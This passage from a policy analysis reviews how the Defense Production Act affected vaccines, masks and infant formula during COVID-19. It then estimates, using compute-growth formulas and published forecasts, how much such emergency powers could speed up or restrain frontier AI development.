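### The drugs and foreign vaccines that had to wait

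The clearest American case of vaccine ratings disrupting another drug was Tepezza, which treats thyroid eye disease. Its maker, Horizon, had booked time at Catalent, which puts drugs into vials. A rated vaccine order forced Catalent to break the agreement, and in December 2020 Horizon warned of a shortage. Bown notes that nobody knows how many other contracts were broken this way.

By the spring of 2021, federal officials had signs that the ratings were crowding out producers of other lifesaving medicines and the seasonal flu vaccine. Johnson & Johnson told GAO that ratings for so many vaccine makers could also lead companies to stockpile supplies they feared losing. HHS replied that global demand was the main cause of the shortages, as manufacturers raced to make enough vaccine for more than 7 billion people. That is probably right, but the ratings still helped determine which producers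 ran short of supplies.

In April 2021, the chief executive of the Serum Institute of India, a vaccine maker, accused the United States of imposing an "export embargo" on vaccine materials, and President Emmanuel Macron of France made a similar claim. Bown calls the accusations factually incorrect because the United States had not banned these exports. However, American suppliers had to fill rated orders first, which left limited stock for other customers.

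American officials did not know enough about foreign factories to judge which ones needed the materials most. They began coordinating supplies with Europe in March and with India in April. On June 4, the government removed the ratings from the AstraZeneca, Novavax and Sanofi contracts. None of these vaccines had American authorization, so the United States gave up little by letting their suppliers serve other customers.

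The United States started fast but fell behind in total vaccine output. In February 2021 it became the first economy outside China to have 100 million doses available. The European Union passed U.S. cumulative output in May, and India passed it in June. Bown cites estimates that by the end of the year European plants had made more than 2.5 billion doses, India 1.6 billion and the United States about 1 billion.

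This was not necessarily a failure of the DPA, because the government had bought doses mainly for Americans and soon had enough. But priority access to supplies gave American plants little reason to build capacity for the rest of the world. Bown suggests that the rule against charging extra for rated orders may also have discouraged suppliers from expanding, although several announced expansions anyway.

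### Why the government was slow

President Trump declared a national emergency on March 13, 2020, and gave HHS authority over medical priorities five days later. Several governors and Democrats in Congress had pressed him for weeks to use the DPA, according to Maryland Matters. The White House preferred to use the law sparingly so as to limit disruption to private companies, and some people, including Trump, associated it with nationalizing industry. But the administration soon became less reluctant, and 58 of the 73 ratings date from 2020.

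HHS was also poorly prepared. Only three of its 20 contracting officers had used Title I before, and the department had given them no formal training in it. FEMA's DPA office had four full-time employees. It borrowed 26 more people during the pandemic, many of whom first had to learn how the law worked.

The government had received warnings. In 2008, GAO recommended that HHS and other departments consider approving programs and rating contracts in advance for supplies likely to be needed in an emergency. In a 2019 pandemic exercise, participants did not know how to use the DPA to relieve medical shortages. HHS afterward recommended more training but had not acted on that recommendation when COVID-19 began.

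Officials also lacked basic information. When Trump issued the GM order, HHS had not set out a plan for buying and distributing medical supplies, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Despite widespread shortages, Trump hasn't come up with a plan* (2020). The government may not have known who Pfizer's suppliers were until Pfizer accepted a rating in December. Outsiders had trouble judging the results afterward. Only four of the 25 rated contracts for medical supplies that GAO found were identifiable as rated in the federal contract database.

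A program for military AI chips would start with more experienced staff, because the Pentagon and Commerce routinely use rated orders. A civilian program might look more like the pandemic effort. Its likely sponsor, the Department of Homeland Security, issued fewer than 400 rated orders in 2019, mostly for hurricanes and other disasters. The department would have to learn the complicated chip supply chain during a shortage, when the companies that understand it best would also be requesting more chips.

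### Infant formula in 2022

The 2022 infant formula shortage was a smaller test of the DPA. In February, Abbott recalled several powdered formulas and closed its plant in Sturgis, Michigan, after reports of bacterial infections in babies. President Biden invoked the law on May 18, and by May 22 Abbott and Reckitt could put priority ratings on their orders for supplies.

These orders were quick, and they were probably harmless because formula uses a small share of the country's sugar and filters. But there is little sign that they ended the shortage. The main problem was a closed factory, and a priority rating for sugar could not make it safe to reopen. Abbott restarted the plant on June 4, lost about two weeks to a flood, and resumed production in July. Meanwhile, the government added to the supply more directly by relaxing import rules and paying for flights that brought in formula from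 abroad.

### What a factory can switch to making

GM could make ventilators quickly because it already had a suitable building, trained electronics workers and suppliers for many of the parts. Mask companies could add machines to plants that already made masks. Production took longer to start when the new product was less similar to what a company already made.

| Product | Where production started | Time needed |
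|---|---|---|
| GM's ventilators | Car electronics plant | Weeks for the first ten, five months for 30,000 |
| N95 respirators | Existing mask plants | About 14 months for a sixfold increase |
| Filling vials with Johnson & Johnson's vaccine | Merck vaccine plant | 7 months |
| Making the vaccine itself | Another Merck plant | No output in the first 9 months |
| Nitrile gloves | Very little US industry | Up to 3 years, as planned in 2021 |
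| Leading AI chips | New TSMC plant in Arizona | About four and a half years |

Merck, one of the world's most experienced vaccine makers, had a rated contract but could not convert a plant to make another company's vaccine before the end of 2021. Converting a factory to make leading-edge chips would be even harder. A factory that makes simple chips for cars lacks the machines, clean rooms and production methods for a modern accelerator, so no order could convert it in a few months.

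Some parts of the AI supply chain are more flexible. An electronics manufacturer could probably switch a plant to assembling servers about as fast as GM switched to ventilators, but it would still need accelerators. Memory makers can also convert ordinary lines to high-bandwidth memory, as they have during the 2026 shortage.

Advance funding like Warp Speed's would also do less for AI. Vaccine makers needed the government to share the risk because they did not know whether their products would work or how long demand would last. The largest AI companies have been willing to take similar risks themselves.

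A better model for AI may be the $18.2 million that the government spent on mask material. A shortage of one cheap part can delay a very expensive product, and the part's maker may be too small or too cautious to expand quickly. However, many suppliers of such parts are in Asia. Ajinomoto, a Japanese food company, makes nearly all the insulating film used in advanced chip packages, and Title III cannot pay for a factory in Japan.

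## How much these powers could speed up or slow down AI

During the pandemic, priority ratings redirected vaccine supplies within weeks, while new mask lines took most of a year. Orders for AI hardware would probably also work faster when they redirect existing supply than when they require new production. The government could move existing machines to a favored user, get industry to make more of them, or help unfinished data centers open sooner. Converting the extra compute from each option into time makes them easier to compare.

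### From compute to months

The compute used to train leading language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020, according to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, updated in November 2026. A lab that suddenly had twice its usual compute could start a training run now that it would otherwise have started some months later. If compute normally grows g-fold a year, it grows g^t-fold in t years. Setting that equal to a one-time gain of k gives the time saved:

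t = ln k / ln g years

If compute grew fourfold a year, doubling it would save six months and quadrupling it would save a year. At the fivefold rate, doubling it would save 5.2 months. Epoch AI's 90 percent interval for the growth rate is fourfold to sixfold a year, and the results vary only slightly across that range.

| One-time gain in compute | Months saved if g = 4 | If g = 5 | If g = 6 |
|---|---|---|---|
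| 10 percent more | 0.8 | 0.7 | 0.6 |
| 50 percent more | 3.5 | 3.0 | 2.7 |
| 2 times | 6.0 | 5.2 | 4.6 |
| 2.5 times | 7.9 | 6.8 | 6.1 |
| 5 times | 13.9 | 12.0 | 10.8 |

The faster a lab's compute is growing, the less time a given increase saves, because the lab would soon have had the extra compute anyway. Government orders could therefore matter more later in the decade, when labs' growth may slow. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) explains that OpenAI and Anthropic have been growing partly by taking a larger share of the world's AI compute. They may be unable to keep doing so within a few years. If their compute then grew only as fast as the computing power of new chips sold each quarter, which rises 2.5-fold a year, doubling a lab's compute would save nine months.

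### Why the real gain is probably smaller

The formula gives an upper bound, because it assumes everything else a lab needs keeps up with its compute. A larger training run also needs more data, and researchers have to test their methods at intermediate sizes first. Berg and Ho (2025), in *How big could an "AI Manhattan Project" get?*, point out that these tests take time however many chips a lab has. They suggest this may partly explain why OpenAI's GPT-4.5 took longer and needed much more human effort than expected. Engineers also have to connect the new machines and adapt software to them, which is harder if the lab uses Nvidia chips and the new ones come from Google or Amazon.

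*AI 2027* assumes that about half of normal AI progress has come from more compute and half from better algorithms. On that assumption, a lab that jumped 5.2 months ahead in compute alone would gain about 2.6 months of overall progress. It might gain somewhat more in practice, because extra compute also lets researchers run more experiments.

Recent evidence suggests that AI progress can speed up substantially without faster growth in compute. METR, an organization that evaluates AI models, studied Anthropic for 11 weeks and estimated that test scores for Anthropic's models had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before. METR judged that changes in the growth of training compute could not explain this, according to 凤凰网's *前OpenAI研究员改口* (2026), a Chinese news report. Outsiders cannot check that judgment because METR removed the supporting evidence from the public version of its study.

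Extra compute could speed up AI progress more once AI systems do most of the research themselves. It could then be used to run more AI researchers as well as larger training runs, so staff and ideas would be less of a constraint. In *AI 2027*, this happens in June 2027, when OpenBrain, the fictional leading company, uses 6 percent of its compute to run 250,000 copies of its model as programmers and 25 percent for experiments. Compute then becomes the main limit on its progress.

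### Moving compute to one lab

Officials could redirect compute fastest by ordering time on machines that already exist. A cloud company might free capacity within days of accepting a rated order, so an order signed in December 2026 could add compute for a lab by January 2027. The main limits are how much compute officials can lawfully redirect and how much of it one lab can use. The DPA probably does not let officials hand a lab its rivals' data centers.

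Epoch AI estimates that at the end of 2025, OpenAI had computing power equivalent to about 1.7 million Nvidia H100 chips, Anthropic probably had a million or more, and xAI had 600,000 to 700,000. Giving OpenAI everything the other two had would have roughly doubled its compute, a gain of about five months. Adding the compute used by the leading labs at Google and Meta would have brought the total to the equivalent of a little over 6 million H100s, which is 3.7 times what OpenAI had and a gain of about ten months.

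An ordinary rated order would do far less. If OpenAI's compute quadrupled in 2026, as Epoch AI thought likely, the company would end the year with nearly 7 million H100-equivalents. A rated order for 100,000 more would add about 1.5 percent, or three days of growth at that rate. To gain a month, OpenAI would need about a million more, which is two-thirds of the capacity of the largest known AI data center.

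Even a large transfer of compute would soon lose much of its value. Suppose a lab has 20 units of compute and would normally have 100 a year later. If the government gives it 30 units from rivals, it immediately has 2.5 times as much, equivalent to 6.8 months of normal growth. A year later it has 130 units instead of 100, equivalent to only two months of growth. To keep its original advantage, the lab would also need the chips its rivals had on order.

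If the government ordered compute moved to one lab, rival labs would lose that compute. Their customers would also be hurt, since labs use much of their compute to answer users' requests. Labs can also get compute from each other without an order by paying enough for it. In 2026, Anthropic agreed to rent all of xAI's Colossus 1 data center, which has about 300,000 H100-equivalents, and part of Colossus 2 for up to $15 billion a year.

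### Making more chips

Raising total chip output would help the whole industry, but the bottlenecks are factories for advanced processors, memory and packaging, most of which are abroad. A chip plant announced in December 2026 would probably begin volume production in 2031. Priority ratings on American chipmaking tools could matter sooner, perhaps in 2027 or 2028, if a nearly finished plant were waiting for the tools.

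The gain would still be small. The world's stock of AI compute roughly tripled in 2025, so industry added two units for every unit that existed at the start of the year. Suppose priority ratings on chipmaking tools let a new plant open six months early and raise chip output by 5 percent during those months. Assuming industry's output is otherwise even over the year, the plant would add 0.05 units, and the stock would reach 3.05 units instead of 3, a gain worth about four days.

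The extra chips would matter more if one lab received all of them. A lab with 15 percent of the stock would then have 0.5 units instead of 0.45, which is worth more than three weeks. Who gets the new chips can therefore affect a lab's progress more than a modest rise in output affects the industry's.

Government money would not change the pace of AI much. Epoch AI expected worldwide capital spending on AI to approach $1 trillion a year in 2026. If Congress approved the Pentagon's full $30.4 billion DPA request and officials spent all of it on AI compute, that spending would rise by about 3 percent. Even if total compute rose by the same percentage, it would speed AI up by only about a week. But the Pentagon wants most of the money for other things, and new money in a tight market may raise prices more than output. Taxpayers would pay, and other chip buyers would lose out if AI chips took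 factory capacity from chips for phones and cars.

### Opening data centers sooner

A rated order could help within months if a nearly finished data center lacked only a transformer, but a new site would take much longer. Epoch AI estimates that companies can build a gigawatt-scale data center in about two years, so one started in December 2026 would open around the beginning of 2029, or in mid-2028 if emergency orders cut six months from the work.

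Opening a large site early could matter to a single lab. If a new site that will provide a quarter of the lab's compute opens three months early, the lab has a third more compute for those three months than it otherwise would. By the formula, that is worth about two months. Other customers for the same transformers and turbines would lose out, as would any neighbors whose objections the government overrode.

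Comparing chips sold with chips in use gives a rough limit on the national effect. By the end of 2025, companies had sold about 20 million H100-equivalents of AI compute, but Epoch AI estimates that only 12 to 16 million were running, depending on how long installation took. If every chip sold had been running, the world would have had 25 to 67 percent more working compute, a gain of two to four months.

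No order could have eliminated that whole delay, since chips have to be shipped and connected. But the estimate leaves out chips that companies never ordered because they had nowhere to put them. If that was common, faster permits and power could have helped more than the estimate suggests.

### Are companies already buying all they can?

Whether emergency orders would add much compute depends largely on whether money or permission is holding companies back. There is a strong case that companies are already buying as many chips as suppliers can provide. AI investment now takes most of the operating profits of the big cloud companies, and the hourly price of renting an AI chip rose about 30 percent in the first months of 2026, according to Epoch AI. OpenAI planned to spend $50 billion on compute that year, three times as much as in 2025. Another buyer with public money would mostly get chips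 that someone else would have bought.

The case for government action is that even Amazon's budget cannot remove some delays, such as those caused by permitting. *Developing an AI Action Plan*, from the think tank Foundation for American Innovation, proposes using Title I to accelerate the production of critical data center parts and Title III to support partnerships with private companies. It also proposes "Special Compute Zones" on federal land for clusters of 5 gigawatts or more, with exemptions from detailed environmental review. These proposals could help with such delays.

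On balance, chips look like the tighter limit nationally, while power and permits are tighter at particular sites. The cloud company CoreWeave said in May 2025 that installing new hardware took about three months, and by late 2025 it had cut this to weeks. This suggests companies with a ready building can start using new chips quickly, but it is weaker evidence about companies without one, and CoreWeave is only one company.

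Berg and Ho also think chips would limit a national AI project before power did. They calculate that the project would need 7.4 gigawatts, less than the 8.8 gigawatts of newly planned gas plants due in the country in 2027. But they assume the government would help, including by using the DPA to prioritize the project's power equipment. Their argument therefore supports both sides to some extent, since power may be manageable partly because the government can remove obstacles to supplying it.

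### What published forecasts credit to the government

Berg and Ho imagine a US government project that consolidates private compute and spends as large a share of the economy as the Manhattan Project or the Apollo program did at its peak. Apollo's share would be about $244 billion a year. They estimate that such a project could carry out a training run of 2×10²⁹ operations by the end of 2027, two years ahead of schedule. That is about 10,000 times as many operations as GPT-4 used.

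They think consolidation alone would multiply the largest project's compute by four or five, bringing progress forward by about a year. The formula gives a similar figure of 10 to 12 months. The rest of their two-year estimate depends on spending and on a slower trend in compute growth than Epoch AI now reports. If compute grew fivefold a year from the level of xAI's Grok 3, released in February 2025, a lab would reach 2×10²⁹ operations around the end of 2028 without a national project. The project's lead would then be about one year instead of two.

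Private spending has also overtaken the $244 billion budget Berg and Ho imagined, which is about a quarter of the spending Epoch AI expected for 2026. Most of the remaining benefit would therefore come from combining the labs' compute, the step for which the government has the weakest legal authority. Berg and Ho say in a footnote that the DPA lets the government requisition the means of generating power, but that authority lapsed in 1953. Their project would also need 27 million H100-equivalents, more than seven times what Meta's Hyperion data center is expected to have by January 2028.

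In one ending of *AI 2027*, a DPA transfer raises OpenBrain's share of the world's compute from 20 to 50 percent. This is a 2.5-fold gain, equivalent to 6.8 months by the formula. But OpenBrain uses the compute partly to make up for research speed it gave up for safety. It shut down a dangerous model that made its research 70 times as fast and replaced it with a safer one that makes it only 20 times as fast. The transfer thus helps the company slow down without losing its lead to China for good.

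In the AI Futures Project's latest forecasts, *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) expect an AI that can replace the best human AI researchers to arrive in 2027, unless there is a substantial deliberate slowdown. They estimate from METR's figures that AI itself has made AI progress 1.7 times as fast as it used to be. None of the forecasting methods they list relies on emergency powers or any other government order to speed up progress.

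These forecasts have also changed by about as much as the largest likely effect of the DPA. In February 2026, Lifland and Kokotajlo's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* found that measured progress was running at about 65 percent of the pace in their AI 2027 scenario. By November, the group thought AI's contribution to research was five months ahead of the scenario. A president who used emergency powers to gain six months would have trouble knowing afterward whether the powers had worked.

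### How orders could slow AI by accident

Transferring compute to one lab could slow the others by as much as it helps that lab. If OpenBrain's rivals went from 50 percent of the world's compute to 20 percent and kept working, they would fall back 6.8 months while OpenBrain moved forward 6.8 months. The gap would grow by more than a year, but the most advanced model might arrive only a little sooner. The country would also lose some of the benefit of several labs trying different ideas, and suppliers that had built equipment to a displaced lab's design might lose their customer.

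Fear of seizure could discourage investment before the government took anything. Epoch AI's *AI in 2030* lists investor sentiment and tight regulation among the most credible reasons compute growth might depart from its trend. If the DPA has become the general-purpose tool Grabow describes, investors cannot assume officials will use it only in wartime.

The risk of seizure would mainly deter projects that were barely worth building. Suppose a data center costs $10 billion, and its owner would receive only $8 billion if the government took it. If the owner would otherwise earn $12 billion, the project is worth building unless the chance of seizure is above 50 percent. If the owner would otherwise earn $10.4 billion, that threshold falls to about 17 percent. Labs might be more cautious than this suggests, because compensation would not make up for falling behind competitors.

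There appears to be no good estimate of how much investment has been lost this way, but the investment boom of 2026 suggests that it was not much. A moderate loss would have a limited effect. If fear cut one year's chip purchases by 10 percent, and the stock of compute would otherwise have tripled, the stock would end the year about 7 percent smaller, a delay of about two weeks. The loss would be more serious if companies stayed cautious for several years.

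Lawsuits could add more delay. The federal court in Los Angeles took nearly five months to rule on California's challenge to the Sable pipeline order. At its usual rate of growth, the compute used for the largest training runs would nearly double in that time. If a judge blocked a transfer of compute for that long, the recipient could buy much of the same capacity in the meantime. If the judge allowed the transfer and a higher court later reversed that ruling, engineers might have to move the work back.

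Officials could also make mistakes. Schadlow, in *Rebooting Defense Production Act*, writes that the Pentagon's DPA offices are often understaffed and lack the expertise to judge many projects, and that other agencies have similar problems. Dodge (2024), who favors wider use of the act, also thinks most agencies fail to use it effectively. If officials moved a tenth of the country's AI chips and the chips sat idle for three months while engineers adapted them, the country would lose 2.5 percent of a year's AI computing, which could easily exceed the expected gain from a small program.

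### Using the powers to restrain AI

A government could also limit AI development deliberately, and could do so faster than it could speed it up, because a limit requires no new factories. In the summer of 2026, more than 1,000 employees of leading AI companies asked the US government to support international work on ways to control the pace of AI development. In AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier*, the group responded with several domestic options:

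- **A temporary pause:** companies would have to stop improving their most capable models. One way to enforce this is to make them use all their compute to serve outside customers.
- **Minimum shares:** companies might have to use at least 70 percent of their compute for outside customers and 25 percent for safety research whose results they publish.
- **Older models for research:** companies could use AI for AI research only if it had finished training at least nine months earlier.
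- **A risk limit:** independent assessors would estimate the danger from each company's work, and the government would require it to stay below a set level, such as a 1 percent chance of existential catastrophe a month.

With minimum shares of 70 and 25 percent of its compute set aside, a company would have 5 percent left for making its models more capable. The group assumes that the published safety research would help capabilities as much as another 5 percent of compute would. If the company had previously used half its compute to improve its models, its effective share would fall from 50 percent to 10 percent. By the formula, this fivefold cut would set it back a year.

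After that, its progress could resume at the old rate, because its total compute would keep growing. AI Futures Project also warns that a constant share gains most of the extra time at lower levels of capability, when that time is less valuable. A limit on total compute would slow growth for longer, though companies could still improve their algorithms.

The group thinks the government could require companies to slow down now, with little time to set up the rules. The DPA would be a doubtful legal basis for such an order. Commerce might try to use an allotment to limit the computing time available for training, but wanting to slow AI would not meet the Act's conditions for rationing, even if officials had good safety reasons.

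Officials would have a better argument for using the DPA to limit an AI company's chips during a real shortage, because the law's allocation power is much better suited to dividing a scarce product among competing needs. *An “Optimistic” 2027 Timeline*, a fictional scenario posted on an online forum, describes such a shortage. China invades Taiwan, and TSMC's engineers destroy their own factory. The president then limits the share of chips that the leading AI company may use, to leave enough for essential work unrelated to AI.

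The government could use the DPA's information power to make companies report how they use their compute, which could help with enforcement. But officials who can decide which training runs go ahead can also favor their friends. National Taxpayers Union's *Recent Defense Production Act Use on AI & Drug Manufacturing* made a similar objection to the Biden administration's AI reporting rules, saying they would make the executive branch a "gatekeeper". The AI Futures Project acknowledges that a government could misuse risk assessments to punish a company it disliked, and thinks equal limits on every company's compute would be safer in that respect.

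Governments could slow AI much more than they could speed it up, if they sustained the effort. In *AI 2040*, a scenario that AI Futures Project recommends but does not predict, the United States and China delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. That delay is ten times the one-year gain from combining the leading American labs' compute. But it would require an international agreement and years of enforcement, far beyond what the DPA provides.

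### The powers compared

The table assumes that Congress keeps the DPA in force and that compute grows fivefold a year. The times saved are upper bounds.

| Power | Size of effect | Earliest effect | How certain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rated order for 100,000 H100-equivalents | About 3 days for a lab of OpenAI's size | January 2027 for rented machines | Fairly high for a military program; lower for a civilian one |
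| Combining the leading labs' compute | 10 to 12 months for the recipient at first; much less for the industry | Months after an agreement | Low without the companies' consent or a new law |
| Rated orders for chipmaking tools | Days for the industry; perhaps weeks for one lab | 2027 or 2028 | Moderate, since the plants may lack other things |
| Title III money | About a week, if the whole $30.4 billion went to AI | 2029 for transformers; 2031 for chips | Low, since Congress has not approved the money |
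| Faster power and permits | Up to 2 to 4 months if every chip already sold could run at once | Months for nearly finished sites; 2028 for new ones | Moderate for equipment; low for overriding state law |
| Limits on compute for improving models | About a year's delay from a fivefold cut; more from a long pause | Weeks after an order | Low under the DPA unless chips are scarce; higher with a new law |
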